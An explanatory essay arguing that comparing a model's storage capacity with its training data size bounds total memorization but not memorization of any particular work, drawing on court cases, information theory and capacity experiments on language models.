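# Why average capacity arguments fail to bound what models memorize

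## The capacity argument and the terms it uses

Machine-learning models sometimes reproduce passages, pictures or personal details from their training data, which researchers call memorization. It matters for copyright, privacy and testing, since a model that has stored the answers to a test will do well on it for the wrong reason. People often argue that memorization on any real scale is impossible because a model is far too small to contain its training data. They infer from the small ratio of model storage to training data that the model has memorized no particular example. This inference is the average capacity argument. The difference in size is real and often enormous, but the ratio is an average over billions of examples, while the disputes usually concern one photograph, one novel or one patient's record.

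A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program shows the model small batches of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The finished model keeps only the weights. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and eight bits make a byte. A model's capacity is the most information about its training data that it can store, measured in bits. Dividing capacity by the number of weights gives bits per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models, well below the 16 or 32 bits that a weight usually takes up on disk.

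### The argument in its strongest form

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Everything a model retains from training sits in its weights, which can hold at most C bits about the training data.
2. Whatever the model retains about single examples has to share those C bits with everything it has learned about the data in general. With n examples, the average example therefore gets at most C/n bits.
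3. An exact record of one example takes far more than C/n bits, even for a model that already knows the general patterns of English or of photographs.
4. So the weights contain no copy of any particular example, or contain one only through a rare fault.

This version is harder to attack than a plain comparison of file sizes because it allows for general patterns. Text and images compress well, and a model that knows English needs fewer bits to record an English sentence. Allowing for this weakens the argument only slightly, because the training data is so much larger than the model's capacity. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. That is roughly one bit for a 500-token page, enough to answer one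 yes-or-no question about it.

### Who makes it

The best-known version of the argument concerns Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, discussed the model in a legal analysis of an artists' lawsuit. EFF compared four gigabytes of weights with more than five billion training images and calculated "less than one byte of information per image analyzed". It first drew the careful conclusion that the model cannot be storing copies of all its training images, and explicitly set aside whether it stores a copy of any of them. But its next paragraph opens, "So the model isn't storing copies." This drops the word "all" and so treats a limit on the average image as a limit on every image. EFF later conceded that a model might recreate an image that occurs many times in its training data, and its legal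 case also relied on other arguments, including fair use and the lack of similarity between most outputs and any one original.

The same calculation reached the High Court of England and Wales in a case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI. In the 2025 judgment, which The National Archives publishes, the judge accepted the evidence of Stability's expert, Professor Brox, that "It is impossible to store all training images in the weights." Brox compared a dataset of about 220 terabytes with a weights file of 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of some 64,000 to one. Since the dataset lists 5.85 billion images, that comes to about 0.6 bytes of weights for an average image of 38,000 bytes. (Stability trained on subsets with about 3 billion images between them, which raises the share to a little over one byte and changes nothing of substance.)

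Brox's sentence is also about all the images taken together, and it is correct when read that way. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical copies of some training images. But Getty did not allege that the weights contained any of its own pictures, and the judge saw no evidence that the model had memorized one. She held that the model "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works". Nobody in the case had to defend the inference from an average over all the images to any particular image, so the ruling is weak support for it. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' briefing *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

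Ars Technica drew the milder conclusion, that copies are a rare fault, in an article about research that had recovered training images from Stable Diffusion. That article is the source of Slashdot's *Stable Diffusion 'Memorizes' Some Images, Sparking Privacy Concerns*. "By definition," it argued, the model "cannot memorize large amounts of data", because the dataset is many orders of magnitude larger than the model. Any memorization must therefore be "small, rare, and very difficult to accidentally extract". The sizes do support "small", as a share of the whole dataset, but they have no bearing on how hard it is to extract a stored image.

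Data protection authorities have reached a similar conclusion without counting bits. The central thesis of the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) is that "no personal data is stored in LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots. The Commissioner argues that a name such as Mia Müller enters the model only as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", that training turns these into abstract relations between fragments, and that such relations do not "relate" to a person in the sense of European law. The Commissioner acknowledges that attackers have made some models reproduce training data, but replies that such attacks may take disproportionate effort or break the law, in which case they would not count under the case law. The Danish authority, which the Commissioner cites in support, likens a model to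 a statistical report that contains only aggregates. These are legal positions, which capacity figures can neither prove nor refute. But the Commissioner also stresses that the training set "can never be fully reconstructed from the model", and this claim, like the capacity argument, is about the training set as a whole.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) summarize the two sides in American copyright suits. Plaintiffs call the models giant copy machines, and defendants tend to reply that the weights hold only "statistical correlations". Cooper and colleagues think both oversimplify. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the US Copyright Office's view is that weights may in some cases contain copies of training data, and the Office leaves the question to the evidence in each case. Carlini (2025),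 who led several of the first studies to recover training data from models, complains that lawyers cite his papers for both conclusions. The confusion arises partly because "memorize" has several technical meanings, most of which rest on a link between probability and storage.

### Probability as code length

A language model processes text as tokens. The Hamburg Commissioner's example sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen." ("Mia Müller has lied") splits into eight tokens, the last two being "ogen" and the full stop. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of entries. After "gel", the model might assign a high probability to "ogen", which completes "gelogen" ("lied"), and a lower one to "b", which completes "gelb" ("yellow"). Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the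 probability of the whole text.

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the model and want to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. They should give short codewords to likely texts and long ones to unlikely texts. If no codeword may begin with another, a codeword of L bits uses up a share 1/2^L of all the available strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than one. Probabilities also add up to one, so the natural choice is to give a text of probability p a share p of the strings, which makes its codeword log2(1/p) bits long. A text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a near-certain text takes almost none. A method called arithmetic coding comes within a bit or two of this length for a whole text. Morris and colleagues compute the length directly from the model's probabilities, without writing out the code.

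Suppose each digit of a ten-digit telephone number is one token. A model with no information about the number gives each digit a probability of 1/10, so encoding each digit takes 3.3 bits and encoding the whole number takes 33. If the model can predict the area code with certainty from the name of the town, only the other seven digits need encoding, which takes 23 bits. If it also gives each of those seven digits a probability of 0.9, encoding them takes about 1 bit in total.

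### Four things "memorize" can mean

Suppose this number belongs to a choir's treasurer and appears on the choir's web page, which a developer has included in a model's training data.

*Unintended memorization* is the information a model holds about its particular dataset beyond general information about the source the data came from. To measure it, Morris and colleagues take the code length of a text under a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the source, and subtract the code length when the trained model is available as well. In practice, they compute the second code length with whichever of the two models gives the text the higher probability. In the example, the reference model can predict the area code and needs 23 bits, while the trained model needs 1, so the unintended memorization is about 22 bits. The area code does not count because anyone who knows the town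 could supply it. The 31 digits of 2^100 would not count either if the model can do the multiplication.

*Label memorization* applies to classifiers, which are models that sort examples into categories. A classifier has memorized an example's label if it predicts the label correctly only when that example was in its training set. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), traces the formal version to the theorist Vitaly Feldman. This version defines memorization as the expected performance on an example when it is in the training data minus the expected performance when it is not, averaged over the randomness of training. For example, a classifier might sort numbers into business and private, and a choir page that looks like a company's might list its treasurer's private number. If classifiers trained with the page get "private" right 95% of the time and those trained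 without it 5%, the difference is 0.9. A classifier can memorize this label without storing the treasurer's digits, because it needs only the one-bit label and enough detail to recognize the page.

*Counterfactual memorization* applies the same subtraction to text. It measures how much better a model does on a text when that text was in its training data than when it was not. A researcher would train many language models, some with the choir's page and some without it, and compare how well the two groups predict the number. The difference is the effect of training on the page. If a town directory in the training data also prints the number, the models without the choir's page will predict it just as well, so the page's counterfactual memorization will be close to zero even though every model has stored the number.

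*Extraction* means getting a model to output a memorized training text in response to a prompt. Here the tester enters the words that precede the number on the page and checks whether the model outputs the number. The extraction probability is the chance that a model, given the start of a training text, produces the exact continuation. If the area code has probability 1 and each of the other seven digits has probability 0.9, the extraction probability is 0.9^7, or 48%. It falls as the continuation gets longer. Cooper and colleagues usually test continuations of 50 tokens, and even at 90% per token, the chance of getting all 50 right is only about 0.5%. They count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a code length of at most about 10 bits for all 50 tokens.

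Researchers disagree about how much extraction proves. Morris and colleagues object that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string, and that a correct output may come from good generalization. Cooper and colleagues answer that when the prompt is the true opening of a passage from the training data and the continuation is long and specific, such a probability almost always means memorization. Both points seem right, for different texts. Extracting a page of a novel is good evidence of memorization, but extracting a sum or a stock phrase proves nothing. A failed extraction is even weaker evidence, because a better method might have succeeded, as Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, another survey.

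Extraction rate and coverage are easy to confuse. The extraction rate is the share of sampled training passages that a tester can extract, while coverage is the share of one work that lies inside extractable passages. A model can have a tiny extraction rate but still have near-total coverage of a single book, as Cooper and colleagues found with *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

### Repeated data and rare data

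The capacity argument assumes that training data consists of many separate examples, each using a roughly equal share of the model's capacity. Real datasets differ from this in two ways, which need different remedies.

The exposure count of a text is the number of times it occurs in training, exactly or nearly so, and a licence notice or a famous poem may have a very high one. Dividing the capacity by the number of examples gives every copy a share, but the model needs only one record for all the copies. In the Llama 3 calculation, a page got about one bit, so 10,000 copies of it would get about 10,000 bits. That is more than enough to store a page of 500 tokens, which takes at most 7,800 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Repetition also increases an example's effect on the weights during training. An agreed technical primer in the Getty judgment, published by The National Archives,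 explains that a single image has only a limited effect on the weights because it competes with the other images in its batch. Training makes its best progress "when many training samples agree on a local or global pattern", and copies of one image agree completely.

The long tail consists of the many rare kinds of example that together make up a large share of the data. Its extreme case is the singleton, a training example that is the only one of its kind in the dataset. Deleting duplicates would not help here, because nothing recurs. The assumption that a model spreads its bits evenly also fails. Common examples need almost no storage because general patterns already predict them, and that leaves capacity for the rest. No pattern predicts the treasurer's last seven digits, so a model can get them right only by storing them. In Feldman's theory, as Usynin and colleagues describe it, a model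 of long-tailed data has to memorize rare examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. On that account, the copies in a model's weights help it succeed, so it is hard to call them a fault.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Comparing a model's size with the size of its training data can put an upper limit on how much the model has memorized in total. This can show that the model has not stored most pages like the choir's, but it cannot rule out that the model stored the choir's page itself. Capacity measurements make the limit more precise by training models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so every bit saved must come from memorization. They do not show how a model divides that capacity among real texts. Theorems can show that under stated conditions any sufficiently accurate learner has to memorize, whatever its design, but their relevance depends on how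 realistic those conditions are.

Retraining a model without chosen examples can show that a given example caused a given behaviour, but it requires training many models, so in practice the models are small. Planting text in the training data lets researchers control how many times it appears in training and observe how memorization grows with repetition, though planted text may not behave like natural text. Extracting text from released models gives the most direct evidence about the systems people use, because recovering a long, distinctive passage shows that the model contains that text.

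Privacy research adds the term membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Success shows that the model retains some trace of the record, perhaps much less than its content. The corresponding protection is differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing any one record changes the probability distribution over trained models by at most a set amount. This guarantee holds for every record rather than on average. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in training data. It makes test scores harder to interpret, because a high score on a leaked question could come from memory or from skill. Telling them apart requires a matched control, a text of the same kind that is known not to have been in the training data.

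## What an average can and cannot bound

The average capacity argument divides a model's capacity of C bits among n training examples. If no example repeats another, the model can memorize at most C/n bits per example on average. A small average limits how many examples can take up a large share of the capacity, but it puts no useful limit on the share of any one example.

### Why the shares add up to at most C

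*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats training a language model as constructing a two-part message. A sender has to transmit the whole training set to someone who knows the general patterns of the language but does not have the trained model. The sender first transmits the model, which takes C bits, and then each example, encoded with the model's help. If the examples are independent draws from a source, no encoding can beat the ideal code length for that source on average, so the average saving on the examples is at most C bits. The sender may get lucky with a particular dataset, but the chance of beating the ideal length by t bits is at most 1/2^t, which for 20 bits is less than one in a million.

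The formal version uses mutual information, written I(X; W), which is the number of bits that knowing W saves, on average, in describing X. Let W be the trained weights and X1 to Xn the examples. What the weights reveal about the whole dataset splits into a chain:

I(X1, …, Xn; W) = I(X1; W) + I(X2; W | X1) + … + I(Xn; W | X1, …, Xn−1)

The vertical bar means that the receiver already has the examples listed after it. The left side is at most C, because the weights cannot reveal more than they contain. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, prove that with independent examples each term on the right is at least as large as the plain share I(Xi; W). Their reasoning is short. The weights and the earlier examples together reveal at least as much about Xi as the weights alone do. The earlier examples on their own reveal nothing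 about Xi, so all of that information has to appear in the term for Xi. Hence

I(X1; W) + I(X2; W) + … + I(Xn; W) ≤ C

The shares can also add up to less than the model holds. Suppose the dataset is two coin flips and the model stores one bit, which records whether the flips matched. That bit doesn't help in guessing either flip alone, so both shares are zero, but it carries one bit of information about the pair.

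Morris and colleagues prove the same inequality for unintended memorization. They assume only that English sentences are independent once the source is known. The sentences are not independent in the ordinary sense, since they share a grammar and a vocabulary.

Total capacity limits the number of well-stored examples because no example's share can be negative. If k examples had at least m bits each, they would use at least k × m bits. That total cannot exceed C, so k is at most C/m. This is Markov's inequality, which applies to any quantity that cannot be negative. For example, if households in a town own one car on average, at most a tenth of them can own ten or more, but you can't work out from the average how many cars a particular household owns.

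If all the examples come from one source and their order makes no difference, I(Xi; W), the expected share of example i, is the same for every i and is therefore at most C/n. But I(Xi; W) is itself an average over every text that could have turned up in position i, so it does not bound what the model stores of the particular text that did. A model that stores one passage in a hundred completely and ignores the others gives every position the same expected share, even though each particular text is either stored or not. Morris and colleagues therefore replace the averaged definition with one that applies to a single text and a single model.

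### A model with 70 billion parameters

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters has a capacity of 2.52 × 10^11 bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Spread evenly over a training set of 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.017 bits per token, or 0.84 bits for a 50-token passage. Each bit that a model holds about a passage doubles the passage's probability, so the average share would make a passage less than twice as likely as it would be for a model that had never seen it.

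Suppose that text the model has not memorized takes 3 bits per token to encode, which corresponds to a probability of one in eight for each correct token. A 50-token passage then takes 150 bits, and the model has about a one in 10^45 chance of producing it in order. At the 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues use for extraction, the same passage takes only about 10 bits. Memorization must account for the other 140 bits, which is about 167 times the average share. The probability per token rises from 12.5% to about 87%.

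By Markov's inequality, the model has capacity for at most 1.8 billion passages of this kind. The training set contains 300 billion passages of 50 tokens, so at most 0.6% of them can be extractable through memory. Even this small fraction could amount to 90 billion tokens of text.

At 3 bits per token, a book of 130,000 tokens (260 pages of 500 tokens) takes 390,000 bits, or 49 kilobytes, to store word for word. This is about 1.5 millionths of the model's capacity. Lack of room is therefore no reason to doubt that the model has stored the book, though this doesn't show that it has.

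These results assume 3 bits per token, a round number chosen for illustration, and real text varies a good deal around any such figure. At 2 bits per token, a passage would need only 90 bits from memory, and the maximum would rise to 2.8 billion passages, or 0.9% of the training set. The results also assume 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure that comes from far smaller models trained on random strings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements as low as 1 bit for facts that a model was trained on only 100 times.

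The true capacity could also be higher than the measured figure, because training does not always find the best possible weights and a measurement shows only what a model held at the time. The only certain upper limit is the number of bits in the weights, usually 16 per parameter. The table shows how much the bound changes depending on which figure is used.

| Bits per parameter | Capacity | Average share of a 50-token passage | Most passages that can have 140 bits | Share of the training set |
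|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5 GB | 0.47 bits | 1.0 billion | 0.3% |
| 3.6 | 31.5 GB | 0.84 bits | 1.8 billion | 0.6% |
| 16 | 140 GB | 3.7 bits | 8.0 billion | 2.7% |

Every row is also calculated as if the model used its entire capacity to store exact passages. A working model needs much of that capacity for grammar, general knowledge and skills, so the real maximum in each row is lower by an unknown amount.

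An average measured by testing a model can miss a stored book just as easily as one calculated by division. The 130,000-token book makes up 2,600 of the 300 billion passages, so a random test of 10,000 passages has less than a one in 10,000 chance of including any of them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, derive the general formula for the chance that a random sample misses the most memorized examples. They recommend looking at the whole distribution, because memorization was very uneven in a model they had trained further on medical questions and other short texts.

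### Copies and the independence premise

Suppose a 100-token passage that takes 300 bits to encode occurs a thousand times in the training data. The model can store it once, in 300 bits, an average of only 0.3 bits per copy. But anyone who has the model can reproduce any copy in full, so the information the model holds about each copy, I(Xi; W), is 300 bits. Over the thousand copies this adds up to 300,000 bits, a thousand times the storage the model used, and with enough copies the sum exceeds the capacity of any model.

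The inequality fails here because the examples are not independent. The term for the first copy is 300 bits. The term for the second is zero, because the receiver already has the first copy and the model adds nothing, although the second copy's own share is still 300 bits. The proof by Bu and colleagues requires that earlier examples give no information about the next one, but here they determine it completely. For any data, the shares can add up to C plus the information that earlier examples give about later ones. The 999 later copies contribute 299,700 bits of this overlap, which accounts for the entire excess.

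Counting each distinct text once restores the sum bound, and the passage is then one example with 300 bits. But n is now the number of distinct texts, which can be much smaller than a token count suggests. If a developer trains a model on the same encyclopedia five times and counts the tokens each time, four-fifths of those tokens are repeats.

Near-copies are harder to deal with, because a quotation inside a review, or an edition with different punctuation, is neither a new example nor an exact duplicate. Removing duplicates before training helps but leaves some behind. Morris and colleagues cut texts from FineWeb, a web dataset that had already been deduplicated, into 64-token sequences and found that 1–2% of them were still duplicates. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would contain 2.3 to 4.7 billion duplicate sequences. The rate may well differ at that scale, but both figures exceed the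 1.8 billion passages that the example model has room for. A share of the data too small to affect the average could therefore account for a lot of memorization.

### Uneven frequencies

Even when every item counts once, the shares can be extremely unequal. Suppose there are a million facts that no general pattern predicts, such as birth dates, and each takes 20 bits to store. A fact's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common fact occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. Linguists call this pattern in word frequencies Zipf's law. The model has 200,000 bits for these facts, 1% of what it would need to store them all.

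The average share is 0.2 bits per fact, but the model could store the 10,000 most common facts completely, at 20 bits each, and nothing about the other 990,000. If a fact's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the stored facts account for 68% of all occurrences, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … comes to about 9.8 after 10,000 terms and 14.4 after a million. Averaged over occurrences instead of facts, the model therefore stores 13.6 bits. It would usually answer correctly when asked about facts in proportion to how often people mention them, but almost never when asked about facts picked from an alphabetical list.

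Minimizing average loss, meaning the average code length of the training text, strongly favors this arrangement. A bit stored about a fact shortens the code every time the fact occurs, so it reduces the average loss in proportion to the fact's frequency. Spreading the 200,000 bits evenly across all facts would save 0.2 bits per occurrence, while using them to store only the most frequent 1% saves an average of 13.6 bits, 68 times as much.

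Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare a learner with limited capacity to someone who packs a knapsack with the items that offer the most value for their weight. They prove that if all facts are equally frequent, each added bit of capacity lowers the minimum achievable loss by the same amount until the facts run out. The loss then doesn't depend on which facts the learner stores, so any preference for some facts over others comes from differences in their frequency.

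Pan and colleagues refine this by letting a model learn a fact partially. They assume that each additional bit about a fact cuts the remaining loss on it by a roughly constant factor, then find the allocation of bits that minimizes total loss. This allocation gives common facts the most bits. Facts beyond a cutoff rank, which rises in proportion to capacity, contribute about as much loss as if the model knew nothing about them. In their experiments, small models also learned only the most frequent facts.

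*The Cost of Compression* (2026), a theoretical paper on factual errors, names two possibilities. Under "selective memory", a learner stores some facts and guesses the rest. Under "forced compression", all the facts must share one limited representation. The average capacity argument tacitly assumes forced compression in which the facts share that representation evenly.

Real frequencies can be more skewed than 1/rank. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) analyses some 65,000 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, and finds that frequency falls roughly as 1/rank^1.23. With that exponent, the top 1% of a million facts would cover about 93% of occurrences, compared with 68% under 1/rank. The exponent varies from about 1 for broad fields to 3 or 4 for niche topics, so the share covered by the top 1% depends on the topic.

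However, a model may fail to store even a frequent fact if other training data is a better use of its capacity. Gu and colleagues found that a small model can be trained on each of a set of invented biographies about 3,000 times and still learn almost none of them, because learning the web text mixed in with them is a better use of its capacity. They also derive from their theory a threshold frequency below which a model does not learn a fact at all. This threshold falls as models grow, so a large model may store a text that is too rare for a small one to store.

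Popular descriptions of compression tend to hide this unevenness. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that the company had squeezed a hundred terabytes of images into "a 2–4 gigabyte file". The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the text on the web, but the blur need not be uniform. Even a real JPEG uses more bits for a face than for a clear sky. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, corrects the metaphor: "Some training data are compressed more than others", and the memorized portions lose nothing or almost nothing. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) concludes that nobody can generalize about memorization even for one model across all of its training data. This is right about individual works but slightly too strong overall, since a limit on the total is itself such a generalization.

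### What the limit on the count rules out

A defender can accept all of this and still correctly reply that the model cannot have copied its whole training set. At 3 bits per token, storing 15 trillion distinct tokens would take 45 trillion bits, about 180 times the capacity of the example model and 40 times the number of bits in its weights. Repeated text lowers the requirement, but more than 97% of the data would have to be repeats for the rest to fit, even using all 16 bits of every weight. No plausible error in the assumptions would close that gap. The defence can therefore show, without testing the model, that a plaintiff is wrong to claim it contains everything it was trained on.

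If the training set has no duplicates, the limit also implies that, under the assumptions above, the chance that memory makes a randomly chosen passage extractable is at most 0.6%. This is a fair starting estimate for an obscure page about which nothing else is known. But people who sue over a model do not choose their texts at random. The works in dispute are often popular and have been copied and quoted many times, so a rate averaged over the whole web is a poor guide to them. Cooper and colleagues make a related complaint that earlier extraction research mostly reported average rates, although copyright questions are about specific works.

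The capacity argument is much weaker for a collection of works than for the whole training set. The example model can hold 84 billion tokens at 3 bits each, so its capacity does not rule out a complete copy of any source smaller than that. According to Gu and colleagues, Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the training tokens for OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models. The same proportion of 15 trillion tokens would be at most 15 billion, or about 18% of the example model's capacity.

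Books3, a pirated collection that figures in several American lawsuits, holds nearly 200,000 books. If they averaged 130,000 tokens each, storing them all word for word would take 78 billion bits, or 31% of the capacity. It is very unlikely that any model has done this, since it would leave much less room for everything else, and Cooper and colleagues found that most models they tested had not memorized most of the books they tried. But that conclusion comes from testing the models and could not have been drawn from the ratio of storage to data.

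The reply fails when the dataset is small compared with the model. Suppose a hospital trains the 70-billion-parameter model further on 10 million tokens of patient records. At 3 bits per token, the records contain 30 million bits, about 0.01% of the model's capacity.

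## Capacity measured in models trained for the purpose

Most of the bounds so far depend on the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, which Morris and colleagues measured by training small models until they could store no more. Their experiments are the best evidence for the capacity view. They show that storage has a limit and that almost nothing of ordinary web passages could be extracted from the models. An appendix to the same paper reports that the passages the models stored best were very unusual.

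### Filling a model with random strings

A model may encode an English sentence in few bits because it has stored the sentence or because it has learned the general patterns of English. Morris and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by training on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries log2(2,048) = 11 bits, and a sequence carries 704 bits. The reference model is exact here because every token has probability 1/2,048, whereas for English it is always an approximation. If a trained model encodes one of its training sequences in 300 bits, the other 404 bits must be in its weights.

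The researchers trained GPT-2-type models from scratch, with one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million weights. Each run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step, and they repeated it with five random seeds. For each model, they varied the dataset size, added up the bits saved on all the sequences, and took the largest total as the model's capacity.

A model stores a small dataset completely, but once the dataset carries more bits than the model can hold, the amount stored stops rising. One model with just under 700,000 parameters stored practically all of a dataset of 4,096 sequences of 32 tokens, which carries 1.44 million bits. When the sequences were 256 tokens long, the dataset carried 11.5 million bits and the model stored 2.44 million. Morris and colleagues predicted the amount stored as either the information in the dataset or 3.64 bits per parameter, whichever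 is smaller. Across sequence lengths from 4 to 256 tokens, their predictions were off by 1.7% on average.

The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision, with individual models ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. Training at 32-bit precision adds 16 bits to each weight, doubling the size of the weights file, but it raised the average by only about a third of a bit, to 3.83. On these figures, a file size like the one the expert used in the Getty case overstates what a model can store by a factor of more than four at 16 bits and more than eight at 32.

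Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, followed the same protocol with a model of 2.2 million weights and got 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83. On 1,024 random sequences that the model had never seen, the saving was under a quarter of a bit each, so the stored bits were specific to the training sequences. But the measured capacity rose with training length, from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, when it was still rising slowly.

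Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. The largest model in these runs had 20 million weights, so applying the figure to a model with 70 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 3,500.

The figure also depends on a great deal of repetition. A model with 6.86 million weights had a capacity of about 25 million bits, enough for 35,600 random sequences. If the dataset is just large enough to fill the model, and training runs for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, each sequence is used about 57,000 times. Very few texts on the web occur that often. When Morris and colleagues used 8 million sequences, or about 250 passes through the data, the total memorized by one model was about 45% below the plateau. They expected longer training to close the gap.

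### Ordinary web text

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, after removing the remaining duplicates. They measured code lengths against two reference models. One was the same size as the tested model but trained on the whole dataset, and the other was whichever model compressed the text best.

The average amount memorized per passage rose with the size of the model and fell with the size of the dataset. The total again levelled off near the capacity measured on random strings, so with ten times as many passages, the model memorized about a tenth as much of each on average. With still more data the total fell, because details of single passages gave way to general patterns that help compress many passages at once. Loss on unseen text rises as the dataset approaches the model's capacity and falls once the dataset exceeds it. Morris and colleagues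 suggest that a model that can no longer store passages one by one has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalization.

Morris and colleagues tested extraction by giving the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checking whether its most likely continuation matched the rest. With very small training sets, the model completed every passage. As the training set grew, the rate fell, though not to zero. It settled at almost exactly the rate for a matched control set of 10,000 passages that the model had never seen. Some web text is so formulaic that a good model can complete it without having read it. Morris and colleagues conclude that, for a large enough dataset without duplicates, generalization accounts for all successful extraction. Their law for membership inference also predicts failure on the average passage.

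The extraction test supports the capacity argument with evidence that dividing bits by examples can't provide. The division doesn't show whether a model spreads its bits thinly or stores a few passages whole, while the test shows that whole passages were at least too rare to affect the rate. If all we know about a passage is that it occurs once in a very large dataset, the best guess is that no one can extract it.

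The result does not cover repeated text, which Morris and colleagues removed. A comparison with 10,000 unseen passages also cannot detect an excess of one in 10,000, which would be 30 million passages in a training set of 300 billion.

### Which passages the models stored

Morris and colleagues also trained two models of equal size, one on random sequences and one on the same number of text passages, and plotted how well each sequence compressed. The random sequences formed a narrow bell curve, so the model had spread its bits about evenly, as the average capacity argument assumes. The text passages compressed better on average but varied much more, with a long tail of passages that compressed badly.

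Researchers studied which passages were memorized most by a model with 20 million weights, trained on more English web text than it could store. They scored each passage by how rare its words were in the dataset. Among passages with any measurable memorization, those with rarer words were clearly memorized more. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized passages contained text in another language, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, that had been included in the English dataset by mistake.

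The passage with the rarest words of all is a Japanese sentence recommending a hostel in Phong Nha for both business trips and sightseeing. It came third in memorization, and the model reproduced the whole of it from a single token. (The paper gives the size of this dataset as 65,536 passages in one place and 260,000 in another, but the finding is the same either way.)

A likely reason is that knowing English doesn't help the model predict a Japanese sentence, so it can lower its loss on the sentence only by storing it. The rare token probably also helps identify the sentence, because if a character occurs almost nowhere else in the training data, the model has only one continuation to learn for it. The hostel sentence may have had near-duplicates in the training data, though. It reads like stock wording from a booking site, and removing exact duplicates would not have removed the same sentence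 about a different hotel. The link between rare words and memorization holds across many passages, so it does not depend on this one.

The extraction rates and the hostel sentence are compatible, since a few passages barely change a rate calculated over tens of thousands of them. But the most memorized passages are predictably the ones unlike the rest of the data, so someone whose record or language is unusual in a dataset has good reason not to rely on the average.

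### Why other measurements give other constants

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge models store and arrived at 2 bits per parameter. They wrote short biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Apart from the name, each person's details carry about 47.6 bits. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters until each fact had appeared 1,000 times, usually in new wording. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3.

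One reason for the lower figure is that they counted only the names and the details, not what a model stored about stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members". Their facts also came up far less often than the random sequences of Morris and colleagues. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, the best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training barely reduced capacity, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

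They also tested whether the models could use what they had stored. After some question-and-answer training on half of the people, a model could usually answer questions such as "What is Anya's birthday?" about the other half. This worked only because the biographies varied in wording. When each person had one fixed text, the model memorized it but could answer almost no questions about it. A chatbot's failure to answer a question about a document is therefore weak evidence that its weights don't contain the document.

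Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with low-value data are the most relevant to the capacity argument. Useful biographies supplied one token in eight. The rest was filler, biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model learned next to nothing about any of them. At 100 exposures, the model stored 20 times less about the useful biographies than it did without the filler. At 300 exposures it stored 3 times less, and at 1,000 exposures 1.3 times less. Repeated filler about just 1,000 people did no harm. When every useful biography began with a marker, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Dividing weights by tokens would have missed these differences, because models of the same size stored different amounts.

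The lowest constant comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), which adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels. The models read four random tokens and had to predict a fifth, drawn from 115 possibilities, so each label carried 6.8 bits of information. They stored 0.785 bits per parameter, or 0.830 if the fitted line is forced through the origin.

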